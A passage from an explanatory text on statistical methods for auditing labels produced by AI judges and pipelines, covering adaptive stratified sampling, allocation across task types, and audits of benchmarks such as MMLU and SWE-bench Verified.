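The researchers counted how many audits it took to estimate the mislabel rate to within 2 percentage points. They ran 100 simulated audits on the Kenyan records and on three public datasets. CIFAR-10N has small photographs labelled by people, ReImageNet has corrected labels for a well-known photo collection, and CleanCoNLL has corrected tags for names in news text.

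| | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,403 | 50,000 | 30,908 | 301,353 |
| Share of labels wrong | about 18% | about 17% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with uniform draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Financial-audit method | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Prior–posterior-ratio method | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Serfling's bound | 4,154 | 4,332 | 4,112 | 4,670 |
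| Wald interval with true variance | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

The figures for the first four methods are medians, and all four let the auditor stop at any time. The financial-audit method draws records uniformly and uses predictions to reduce the variance. The prior–posterior-ratio method is an earlier confidence sequence for random draws without replacement. Serfling's bound holds whatever the error rate, but only for a sample size fixed in advance. The Wald interval is the textbook interval, calculated here with the true variance, which no auditor would know.

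On the Kenyan records, ATLAS needed less than a sixth as many audits as the prior–posterior-ratio method. Most of that saving remained when ATLAS drew records uniformly, which took only 814 audits. Learned allocation then reduced the number by about another quarter. When the researchers fixed every predicted error rate at 50%, the median rose to about 2,450 audits, so learning the strata's error rates was essential even with uniform draws.

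ATLAS also needed fewer audits than the Wald interval on the Kenyan records, but the Wald interval used neither strata nor predictions. Judging by the factor of 1.9, a fixed-size sample that used both would have needed only about half of ATLAS's 603 audits, so being able to stop at any time still seems to require extra audits.

On CleanCoNLL, the financial-audit method had the lowest median number of audits among the methods that allow stopping at any time, 233 against 281 for ATLAS. But it reached the required precision within 5,000 audits in only 75 of the 100 runs, while ATLAS reached it in all 100. An auditor who chose by the median alone would accept a one-in-four risk of doing 5,000 audits without reaching that precision.

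Of the four datasets, CleanCoNLL is the most like a pool of accepted labels, because few of its labels are wrong. A margin of two percentage points either side is loose when the true rate is 1.2%. The half-width formula gives about 3,600 audits for a margin of half a point, assuming predictions don't lower the variance. Learned allocation also saved only 12 audits on this dataset, so the Kenyan savings may not carry over to accepted labels.

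Similar methods work when language models act as judges. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, set each item's chance of human review in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of its human label, with a fixed minimum chance. They estimate it from earlier human labels rather than from the judges' stated uncertainty or disagreement. On Chatbot Arena votes, their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competitor.

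Gao and colleagues also give a formula for the gain from the best allocation. If the minimum isn't binding, this allocation lowers the variance per item by the variance of the items' standard deviations divided by the share of items audited, so there is no gain when all items are equally uncertain.

### When the predictions are overconfident

The intervals stay valid however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions can lengthen the audit. Lin and colleagues tested this on the Kenyan records by making the predicted error rates more extreme. When a predicted rate of 10% became 1.2%, the saving from learned allocation fell from 26% to 8%. When 10% became less than 0.02%, learned allocation needed a median of 1,260 audits, 43% more than uniform draws with the same predictions.

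The extreme predictions ranked the strata correctly by uncertainty but did harm by exaggerating the differences, which moved too many audits away from strata that looked nearly free of errors. The 30% of draws allocated proportionally did not prevent this. Making the predictions less extreme barely changed the saving, which agrees with the tests on human preference data, where moving the judges' scores towards the middle usually helped.

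The starting prediction matters in the same way. ATLAS needed 603 to 631 audits when it started from an assumed accuracy between 20% and 80%. When it started from an assumed accuracy of 100%, it needed 2,352, more than uniform draws needed from the same start. An auditor of accepted labels should therefore not start from the judge's stated confidence, which may be close to 1 for most labels.

Early mistakes also have lasting effects. In another test, the researchers reversed the predicted ranking of the strata for the first 100 audits and then let ATLAS learn normally. It still needed 17% more audits than uniform draws. When they reversed the ranking throughout, 35 of the 100 runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 audits.

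### Weighting errors by consequence

Every error counts equally toward the mislabel rate. For other scores, ATLAS calculates how much each possible correction would change the score, and $\hat\sigma_g$ becomes the predicted standard deviation of these changes in the stratum. A stratum with uncertain labels then gets few audits if correcting them would barely change the score.

ATLAS approximates the logarithm of diversity with a sum over records, because diversity itself isn't such a sum. Each record that experts verify as species $s$ contributes $\ln(1/\hat p_s)$, where $\hat p_s$ is the species' predicted share. A record of a species with a 60% share contributes 0.5, and a record of one with a 1% share contributes 4.6. Changing a label from a rare species to a common one therefore changes the total a lot.

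Suppose 1,000 records have the submitted labels in the table below. The last two columns give the chance that the Neyman part of the rule draws each stratum next, first with all errors counted equally, then with errors weighted by their effect on diversity.

| Submitted label | Records | Predicted errors | Errors count equally | Errors weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 600 | 10% are zebras | 59.6% | 49.3% |
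| Zebra | 390 | 10% are cattle | 38.7% | 32.1% |
| Lion | 10 | 50% are cattle | 1.7% | 18.6% |

Weighting multiplies the chance of checking a lion label by 11, but common labels still get most of the draws because there are so many of them.

Lin and colleagues compared this rule with uniform draws and with a rule that favours uncertain labels regardless of consequence. They used four main scores. *Precision* is the share of records with a given label that are labelled correctly, and *F1* is a standard measure that counts both wrongly assigned and missed labels. The target half-width was 5% of the interval's midpoint for the first two scores and 2 percentage points for the F1 scores.

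| Score | Uniform draws | Uncertainty only | Weighted by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species diversity, Kenya | 2,550 | 1,913 | 1,625 |
| Precision of the three worst classes, CIFAR-10N | 6,550 | 6,188 | 3,850 |
| F1 for human-made objects, ReImageNet | 7,638 | 3,363 | 2,250 |
| F1 for names, CleanCoNLL | over 10,000 | 2,800 | 2,638 |

Weighting by consequence reduced the median number of audits by 6% to 38% compared with the uncertainty rule. The reduction was largest for the three worst classes, where most of the uncertain labels belong to classes that don't affect the score, and smallest for names in news text.

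The Kenyan diversity audit used a more cautious mixture than the mislabel-rate audit. It drew 40% of its records in proportion to stratum size, 30% by the weighted Neyman rule and 30% by a rule that limits how extreme a single observation can be. Reviewers still had to check 1,625 records, which may be too many for a landowner's project. The researchers therefore also tried a statistical model that shares information between related strata, which reached the same precision with a median of 250 records.

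The model's interval at the stopping point contained the true diversity in 96 of 100 runs, but every interval up to that point contained it in only 71. An auditor who stopped for another reason, such as liking the result, would have no coverage guarantee, so the saving depends on trusting the model.

The payment formula also uses the number of species present, which a single record can change. A small sample can't reliably establish this number because, although one verified photograph proves that a species is present, proving that it is absent means checking almost every record. Lin and colleagues show that a procedure with at most a 4.5% chance of wrongly declaring a species absent must check at least 95.5% of the records on average, or about 31,900 of the Kenyan ones.

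### Drawing the variances at random

ATLAS protects neglected strata by reserving a fixed share of the draws. TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues propose, does so by accounting for the auditor's uncertainty about each stratum. The rule that failed in their test on online comments treated each estimated variance as exact.

TS-Neyman keeps a probability distribution for each stratum's variance instead. Before each audit it draws one plausible variance $\tilde\sigma_h^2$ per stratum from these distributions and calculates

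$$\frac{N_h^2\,\tilde\sigma_h^2}{n_h\,(n_h+1)},$$

which is how much one more audit would reduce the variance of the estimated total if the drawn value were true. The next audit goes to the stratum with the largest result. This way of choosing is called *Thompson sampling*. A stratum with few audits has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another check.

For instance, an auditor of the 100,000-label pipeline might have found no errors in 100 confident labels and eight errors in 40 of the least confident ones. With one of the starting distributions in the paper's tests, a typical draw of the variance for the confident stratum is 0.005, which corresponds to a 0.5% error rate. The formula then gives about 3,200 squared labels for the confident stratum and 2,600 for the least confident one. The next label checked would usually be a confident one, whereas the failed rule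 would have put the value of checking one at zero.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that, as the audit grows, each stratum's share of the audits converges to the Neyman allocation computed from the true variances, and the variance of the estimate approaches the smallest possible. These guarantees are for very large samples. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, study finite samples for the related problem of estimating several separate averages. They find that learned allocation can beat an even split at modest sample sizes if the variances differ and the pilot is informative enough.

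On the online comments, TS-Neyman's mean squared error was 0.90 to 1.08 times that of Neyman allocation with the true variances, for budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, it allocated an average of 695 to the least confident fifth, close to the optimum of 703. Its error was 7% to 14% lower than that of equal allocation, which is the same as proportional allocation here.

The advantage was larger in a simulated population of 100,000 items, where error rates ranged from 2% in the largest of five strata to 35% in the smallest. TS-Neyman's error was at most 1.14 times the optimum, compared with 1.36 to 1.49 times for equal allocation. The error of a two-stage rule that used its pilot variances without adjustment reached 38 times the optimum.

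TS-Neyman has two drawbacks that ATLAS avoids. It pools early and later labels from each stratum, so its estimate can be slightly biased in small audits. Its theory also gives no confidence sequence, so an auditor should fix the budget in advance. In testing, both methods received an expert answer after every draw, and Morikawa and colleagues warn that delayed or batched answers can affect TS-Neyman's early allocations.

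## One audit budget across many task types

When the strata are task types, such as spam, abusive comments and medical questions, the team responsible for each task will want to know that task's error rate. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate sends most of the audits to the task with the most labels, so teams with smaller tasks learn very little about their own error rates.

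### Three tasks and 900 audits

Suppose a judge has accepted 90,000 spam labels (2% wrong), 9,000 abuse labels (5% wrong) and 1,000 medical labels (10% wrong), for an overall error rate of 2.35%. The budget covers 900 audits. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, without the finite population correction.

| Allocation | Audits (spam/abuse/medical) | Overall | Spam | Abuse | Medical |
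|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 810/81/9 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Neyman | 763/119/18 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Square root of size | 633/200/67 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 300/300/300 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The correction matters most for the medical labels under equal allocation, where experts check 300 of the 1,000. It lowers the standard error from 1.7 to 1.4 points.

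Neyman allocation gives the medical task only 18 audits because the task hardly affects the overall error rate. If the task's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 points. But 18 audits find 1.8 errors on average, and 15% of the time they find none. If the medical team skipped its audit and assumed the overall error rate of 2.35%, it would be wrong by 7.65 points, only slightly more than the audit's standard error of 7.1 points.

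Equal allocation gives the medical team a usable estimate but more than doubles the variance of the overall rate. As a compromise, allocating by the square root of task size nearly halves the standard error for the medical task. It takes 130 audits from the spam task, which raises the overall variance by only 11%.

### Power allocation

The proportional, square-root and equal rules are all cases of *power allocation*, which makes the number of audits proportional to a power of stratum size:

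$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h^{a}}{\sum_k N_k^{a}} .$$

Bankier proposed power allocation in 1988 for surveys meant to produce reliable figures for both a country and its regions. An exponent of 1 gives proportional allocation, 1/2 gives the square-root rule, and 0 gives equal allocation.

Bankier's own rule also multiplies by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Keto and Pahkinen (2015) therefore class it with Neyman allocation, because it needs estimates of such quantities for each area. For error rates, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or 7 for the spam labels and 3 for the medical ones. The rule gives spam more weight because it aims at relative precision, and being off by one percentage point matters more when the error rate is 2% than when it is 10%. Combined with the square root of size, the coefficient would give the medical task about 33 audits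 instead of 67.

To choose the exponent, an auditor has to decide how much the precision of a small task matters. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe an objective from earlier work by Longford that makes this choice explicit. It adds up the mean squared errors of the area estimates, each weighted by the area's population to the power $q$, and can give the national estimate a priority of its own. Without that extra priority, and with plain stratum averages as the estimates, the best allocation is

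$$n_h \propto N_h^{q/2}\,S_h .$$

Setting $q=2$ gives Neyman allocation, while $q=0$ makes every task's variance count equally.

According to a review by Molefe (2022), designs that optimise such objectives sometimes give the smallest areas no sample. The reviewed studies also found that simpler designs that sample every area, such as power allocation, come close to the optimum. An area can go without a sample when its estimate is based partly or wholly on the overall average. For the medical task, giving equal weight to the result of 18 audits and the overall rate would lower the typical error from 7.1 to 5.2 points. But the estimate would average 6.2% instead of 10%, which would hide some of the difference that the medical team needs to know about.

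Setting a minimum number of audits per task avoids borrowing. If the medical task gets 100 audits and Neyman's rule divides the other 800, the overall standard error is 0.52 points, the same as under the square-root rule. The medical standard error falls to 3.0 points, but the abuse-label standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

### Dividing human validation among many AI-assisted tasks

An auditor with dozens of tasks may not know in advance which ones need the most human checks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) considers a firm that uses a language model for many tasks, such as coding customer reviews, scoring service calls and predicting survey answers, but has the budget for only a limited number of human labels. Ye and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and an existing survey, but not yet in a working firm.

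For each task $q$, the firm wants the average human answer. It estimates this with PPI++, the difference estimator with a tuning weight. Predictions cost so little that the analysis treats them as unlimited, which leaves the $n_q$ human labels as the only source of noise. The variance of the estimate is then $A_q/n_q$, where

$$A_q = \min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\mathrm{Var}\left(Y_q-\lambda\,\hat Y_q\right) .$$

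Here $Y_q$ is a human answer and $\hat Y_q$ is the model's prediction of it. $A_q$, which Ye and colleagues call the *rectification difficulty*, is the variance in human answers that remains after the best use of the predictions. If the best $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and the correlation between answers and predictions is $r$, then $A_q=\mathrm{Var}(Y_q)(1-r^2)$, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance.

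One task can have a higher difficulty than another even if the judge predicts its verdicts better. Suppose a judge's scores are useless on a task with 2% errors but have a correlation of 0.7 with the verdicts on a task with 30% errors. The difficulties are 0.02 and 0.11, so the second task needs more audits.

If each task has an importance weight $w_q$ and each label costs $c_q$, the firm minimises $\sum_q w_qA_q/n_q$ within a budget $B$. The solution is a square-root rule:

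$$n_q = B\,\frac{\sqrt{w_qA_q/c_q}}{\sum_j\sqrt{w_jA_jc_j}} .$$

This is Neyman allocation with costs, except that $w_q$ replaces the squared share of labels and $A_q$ replaces the variance within the stratum.

The weights make this a different problem from estimating one overall rate. If the judge's scores were no help in the example with three tasks, equal weights would assign 192 audits to spam, which has 90% of the labels, 298 to abuse and 410 to medical labels. The medical standard error would be 1.5 points, but the overall standard error would be 0.92 points, compared with 0.50 for a simple random sample. Weighting each task by its share of the labels would assign 524 audits to spam, 258 to abuse and 118 to medical labels, with an overall standard error of 0.56 points. The result matches Neyman allocation only if the weights equal the squared shares.

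### Learning the difficulties while labelling

Because the firm doesn't know the difficulties, it has to estimate them as the human labels come in. The policy of Ye and colleagues works as follows:

1. Collect a few human labels for every task. The simulations used three.
2. Estimate each task's tuning weight and difficulty $\hat A_q$ from its labels.
3. Add a margin $\rho_q$ for uncertainty, which gives the *upper confidence bound* $U_q=(\sqrt{\hat A_q}+\rho_q)^2$.
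4. Buy the next label for the task with the largest value of $w_qU_q/(c_qn_q^2)$.
5. Update that task's estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

The quantity in step 4 is roughly how much one more label would reduce the weighted variance per unit of cost, if the difficulty were as high as the bound. The margin shrinks as a task gets more labels. Suppose, with invented margins, that one task has three identical labels, an estimated difficulty of 0 and a margin of 0.3, while another has 20 labels, an estimated difficulty of 0.2 and a margin of 0.12. With equal weights and costs, the values are 0.01 and 0.0008, so the next label goes to the first task, even though it looks easier. Without the margins, the first task's value would be 0 and it would never get another label.

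Ye and colleagues prove that the policy's excess over the best possible weighted variance shrinks in proportion to $\ln B/B^2$, while the variance itself shrinks only as $1/B$. The proof is of little use for small budgets. For answers scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1,000, its constants require more than 200,000 starting labels per task, so the experiments are better evidence of how the policy works in practice.

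The survey experiment used answers from more than 2,000 Americans to 68 multiple-choice questions, each treated as a task. GPT-4o had predicted each person's answers from their profile. For 38% of the questions, the predictions did not reduce the variance. The table shows how far each method's total variance was above the minimum, which requires knowing the true difficulties.

| Human labels | Upper confidence bounds | Equal allocation | Pilot, then Neyman |
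|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.5% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 10.6% | 19.7% |
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 10.3% | 9.9% |

Equal allocation did fairly well because the number of labels a question needs grows only with the square root of its difficulty. Difficulties ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question needed only about three times as many labels as the easiest. At a budget of 1,000, the adaptive policy would save about 7% of the labels.

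The pilot design used 30% of the budget remaining after the starting labels for equal sampling, then relied on the resulting difficulty estimates to allocate the rest. At a budget of 1,000, those estimates were based on only about six labels per question. Increasing the pilot's share to half cut the excess from 19.7% to 6.4%, while reducing it to a tenth raised the excess to 66.9%. The adaptive rule without a margin had an even larger excess, 127.6%.

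The advantage of adapting the allocation depends on how much the tasks differ. When Ye and colleagues rescaled all the difficulties to be equal, equal allocation was optimal, and their policy had 1.9% more variance than the optimum. When they let the importance weights range from 0 to 2, the excess variance rose to 27.9% for equal allocation but stayed near 4% for their policy. Grouping the 68 questions into 14 modules also made the tasks less alike. With 200 people, each assigned to one module, the excess was 3.8% for their policy and 29.7% for equal allocation.

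These percentages compare allocations using the true difficulties, so they don't measure the actual errors of the estimates. They leave out the noise from fitting the tuning weights and any bias from letting early answers influence later sampling.

Accepted labels would also be a harder test of the policy. A task with an error rate of 2.5% has a variance of about 0.024, the same as the easiest survey question, and its three starting labels would all be right 93% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest using the policy with at least about ten tasks and ten labels per task. If 2% of a task's labels are wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors 82% of the time, so the margins would determine most of the allocation at first.

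### A hundred questions from every MMLU subject

An earlier audit shows the drawback of equal allocation on real data. MMLU, which was a standard measure of language models for years, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all.

They estimated that 6.49% of the questions had errors. This figure weights each subject by its size, as a stratified estimate should. The raw share in the sample was lower, at 5.93%, because some large subjects had high error rates. One passage of the paper puts it above 9%, but the paper's table of counts contradicts that. Errors included unclear questions and questions with several right answers. The answer key had the wrong option for only an estimated 1.42% of questions.

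Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions reviewed, 33 of them wrong answer keys. Because the review covered 100 of the subject's 166 questions, the standard error is only about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 63%. But the experts did not always agree. Cohen's kappa in virology was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

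Equal allocation gave every subject a useful estimate, but it was inefficient for the overall rate. The experts reviewed every question in the ten subjects that have exactly 100, but only 6.5% of the 1,534 in professional law. The published counts give a standard error of 0.48 points for the overall rate, compared with 0.25 for a simple random sample of 5,700 questions. A random sample of about 2,200 would have been as precise. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from professional law, which received 100 reviews but would have received 623 under proportional allocation.

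A hundred reviews per subject can still be too few to compare models on that subject. Gema and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology once they removed the flawed questions. But it tied with three other models, and all ten models in the new comparison got between 37 and 40 of the 43 remaining questions right.

The researchers released the reviewed questions as MMLU-Redux and invited others to check the remaining 8,342. Global MMLU, a later project, examined which questions are culturally biased. MMLU-Pro, developed at the same time as MMLU-Redux, filtered and extended the original test and re-annotated parts of it. Gema and colleagues found that some of the old errors remained in MMLU-Pro.

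### Crossing task type with confidence

An auditor who wants to find the tasks with the most confident errors could make a separate cell for each combination of task and confidence band. Molefe and Clark note that survey domains are often cross-classifications like this, and they call a domain small when its own sample can't give a precise enough estimate. By that standard, most cells in a labelling audit are small. Twenty tasks and five confidence bands make 100 cells, so 900 audits allow nine per cell. If 2% of the labels in a cell are wrong, nine audits find no errors 83% of the time.

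The medical task shows how quickly the audits run out. Suppose its 1,000 labels divide by confidence as follows:

| Confidence | Labels | Error rate | Audits if the task gets 9 | Audits if the task gets 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 5% | 7.2 | 54 |
| Middle | 150 | 20% | 1.4 | 10 |
| Low | 50 | 60% | 0.5 | 3 |

With nine audits, rounding down leaves the low-confidence cell with none, although it holds 30 of the task's 100 errors. With 67 audits, every cell gets some, and crossing lowers the standard error for the task from 3.7 to 3.4 points. But the estimates for single cells are imprecise. If one of the ten labels checked in the middle cell is wrong, an exact 95% interval for that cell's error rate runs from 0.3% to 45%.

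Each cell also needs at least two audits before its variance can be estimated from its own results. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* treats two units per area as the natural minimum under equal allocation. With 100 cells, that minimum uses 200 of the 900 audits, leaving 700 for the auditor to allocate freely.

Ordinary confidence intervals need many more audited labels. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) checked such intervals for audits that test whether a model does better on a benchmark's published questions than on rewordings of them. Most questions show no difference, just as most accepted labels show no error. In one population of 1,000 questions where differences were rare, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 91.3% of the time with 50 questions and 94.7% with 200. Their rule of thumb is to switch to a wider interval that makes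 no assumption about the distribution when an audit has fewer than 200 questions or fewer than 30 differences.

If that rule were applied to errors, the spam labels alone would need about 1,500 audits. Under Neyman allocation, all 900 audits across the three tasks would find only about 23 errors. Unequal strata did less harm in the same tests. When the strata were very unequal, the intervals for the overall average contained the true value 94.4% to 94.9% of the time.

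An auditor can therefore keep confidence bands separate within each large task and merge bands in the small ones before drawing the sample. With the right weights, the same audits can still give an error rate for each task and for each confidence band across all tasks. Each of these rates draws on far more labels than any single combination of task and band.

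## Searching for confident errors and counting them

A team may want to find as many confident errors as it can, to correct them and learn what causes them, or it may want to know how many there are. The method that finds the most errors often gives a poor estimate of the total. In the pipeline with 100,000 accepted labels, 1,000 reviews of the least confident labels would find about 200 errors, compared with 20 in a simple random sample and 52 under Neyman allocation. But those reviews would find none of the 400 errors in the confident stratum and couldn't be used to estimate how many such errors exist.

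### Searches for unknown unknowns

Machine-learning researchers call a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence an *unknown unknown*. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2015) challenged people to find such cases. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2016) automated the choice of where to look. Its method divides the cases into groups and uses a *bandit algorithm* to repeatedly pick a group to check, favouring groups that have already produced many errors but still trying the others. It doesn't require knowing how the model works or what data it was trained on. A team can use the errors to retrain the model, or switch it off for the kinds of case where errors cluster.

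Later work applied the idea to education. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) describes a search for unknown unknowns in two models that predict student success, using data from six courses. The researchers found that these errors were a serious problem for the models. They also studied whether seeing the errors changed instructors' view of the model.

The results of such a search don't give an error rate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are four groups of 2,000 accepted labels, with 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 10% of them wrong, so the overall rate is 3%. An auditor checks ten labels in each group and then 160 more in the worst one. On average this finds 17 errors in 200 checks, nearly three times as many as a random sample would, but the raw share of 8.6% overstates the overall rate by the same factor. Weighting the groups by size helps only partly, because 82% of the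 time the 30 checks in the other three groups find none of the 40 errors there.

### SWE-bench Verified and the problems that models failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code. It solves the problem if the changed code passes automated tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers filter 1,699 older problems. In the six months before early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress.

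OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function by a name that was not in the description, so many correct solutions failed. In another 26, the tests covered functionality that was not in the description, and the remaining seven had other faults.

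This was a sensible choice of problems for OpenAI's question. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, and flawed tests could account for many of those failures. But the audit can't establish how many of the 500 problems are flawed. The share could be anywhere from 16.4% (82 problems), if the other 362 are all sound, to 88.8% (444 problems), if they are all flawed. These identification bounds take 82 as the exact count, although OpenAI calls 59.4% a minimum.

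Neither end of the range is likely. Flawed tests make models fail, so the problems o3 failed should contain more flaws than the rest. But passing a problem doesn't prove its tests are sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, a later model, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has seen a problem or its solution in training can pass tests that would reject other correct solutions.

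Tests can also be too lenient and pass wrong code. These wrong solutions are the closest counterpart to confident errors among accepted labels. An audit of problems that models usually fail would miss most of them, because they passed the tests.

A modest random sample would have narrowed the range considerably. Suppose the engineers had also reviewed 60 of the other 362 problems, drawn at random, and found six flawed. They would estimate 36 flawed problems among the 362 and 118 among all 500, or 23.6%. The standard error would be 2.6 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 29%. The extra reviews would take less than half as much work as the original audit.

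### Reviewing only what an algorithm flags

Northcutt and colleagues (2021) sent reviewers only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. The number of errors confirmed in such a review is a minimum for the whole dataset, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

Without human review, the number of flagged labels doesn't give even a minimum for the number of errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes a check of MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer from three models agreed on an option that the answer key marked as wrong. The 95% interval of 7.6% to 10.5% is for the rate of these conflicts, and the key's error rate could lie outside it. The models may all make the same mistake on a correctly labelled question, or they may make the same mistake as the key, which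 the check would miss. The researchers therefore call the 134 questions candidates and use the list to decide what people should review.

The choice of model also affects what such a review can find. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) audits the tasks one agent failed, and acknowledges as a limitation that other agents might fail different tasks and reveal more faults in the benchmark. A second check on 50 items showed that reviewers agreed well on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault (kappa of 0.85). This agreement supports the verdicts on the tasks they examined but gives no information about the tasks the agent passed.

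A review can cover both flagged and unflagged cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), an automatic pipeline judged whether cases from AI agents' work on business tasks were grounded in the evidence. Two people then reviewed 60 cases the pipeline had called grounded and 60 it had called ungrounded. Both confirmed all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30, so about half of the ungrounded labels looked wrong.

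The 60 confirmed labels, if drawn at random, are good evidence about the 18,106 labels that the pipeline called grounded. Even then, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%, or about 880 wrong labels. The paper warns against concluding that all 18,106 are correct. It also notes that estimating how common each of the two kinds of label is from a sample split evenly between them requires weights.

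### Estimating what two searches missed

When several people or models search separately, the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate roughly how many items they all missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference with 1,000 submissions, where three AI reviewers nominate 200 papers and experts accept 120 of them. Any number of the other 800 could be acceptable, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the acceptable papers.

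Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The second reviewer therefore caught 6 of the first one's 36, or a sixth. If the two work independently, the second also caught a sixth of the papers that the first missed. Those 30 papers imply that the first missed 180, of which both missed 150:

$$\text{missed by both} = \frac{30\times30}{6} = 150 .$$

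If the reviewers tend to notice the same papers, the second catches less than a sixth of what the first misses, and both miss more than 150 acceptable papers. In that case, they found at most 44% of the acceptable papers (120 of 270).

Two experts who search separately for confident errors could do the same calculation if they record who found what. The result is a minimum if they tend to notice the same obvious errors. If they divide the material, with one reading spam labels and the other medical labels, the overlap will be small because of the split, and the formula will give too high a number.

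A random sample doesn't need such an assumption. In the conference example, reviewing 192 of the other 800 papers at random would estimate the missed share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If at least 150 of the 800 are acceptable, the review would also find at least 36 of them on average. A fourth AI reviewer similar to the other three would add at most 30 acceptable papers, although checking its nominations might take far fewer expert reviews. A random audit can therefore find more than another search when searchers keep finding the same things.

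### When confidence sends reviewers to the wrong place

The most common way to search for errors is to review the least confident labels first. This finds more errors than random review only if those labels have a higher error rate than the whole pool. In a pool with 5% errors, 100 random reviews find five on average. If only 3% of the 100 least confident labels are wrong, for example because the judge gives low confidence to long but easy items, reviewing those labels finds three.

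*Proxy Confidence* (2026) tests ranked review on AI agents that call software tools. The researchers corrupted one call in each run and let a reviewer check one call. They used a second model's probabilities as the confidence score. Ranking by this score repaired the error in 92% of runs on a dataset called xLAM and 65% on one called NESTFUL, compared with 42% and 40% for a randomly chosen call. The planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

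On AppWorld, another set of agent tasks, the score was useless. The probability that it rated a wrong step as riskier than a right one was between 0.39 and 0.47, which the researchers regard as chance level. If the true probability is below 0.5, reviewing the riskiest-looking steps first does worse than random on average over all budgets. The agent performed about equally well when the researchers gave it random numbers in place of confidence scores.

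Some teams measure confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure with 53 people in a graduate course, who collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Those majority answers were wrong 48% of the time (95% interval: 40% to 56%).

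Ding's figures also show what a team would gain by reviewing only the answers with less than 80% agreement:

| Model | Share of answers to review | Approximate share of all errors they contain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step | 41% | 61% |

A random 23% of GPT-4.1's answers would contain 23% of its errors, so ranking by agreement was only slightly better than chance for that model and left about 70% of the errors unreviewed. The ranking worked better for the smaller model, which agreed with itself less often.

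GPT-4.1 is an old model, and ordinary labeling is usually much easier than answering GPQA questions, so the 48% won't carry over to most pipelines. Some of the questions may also have wrong answer keys. But a small follow-up on 48 questions found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was less consistent, was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

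Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. For Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents judged whether 2,737 security scanner warnings were genuine. All four were wrong on 574 of them, so a pipeline that accepted unanimous verdicts would have accepted all 574 errors. Independent errors would have produced about 120. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, but without it the count was still 309, compared with an expected 65.

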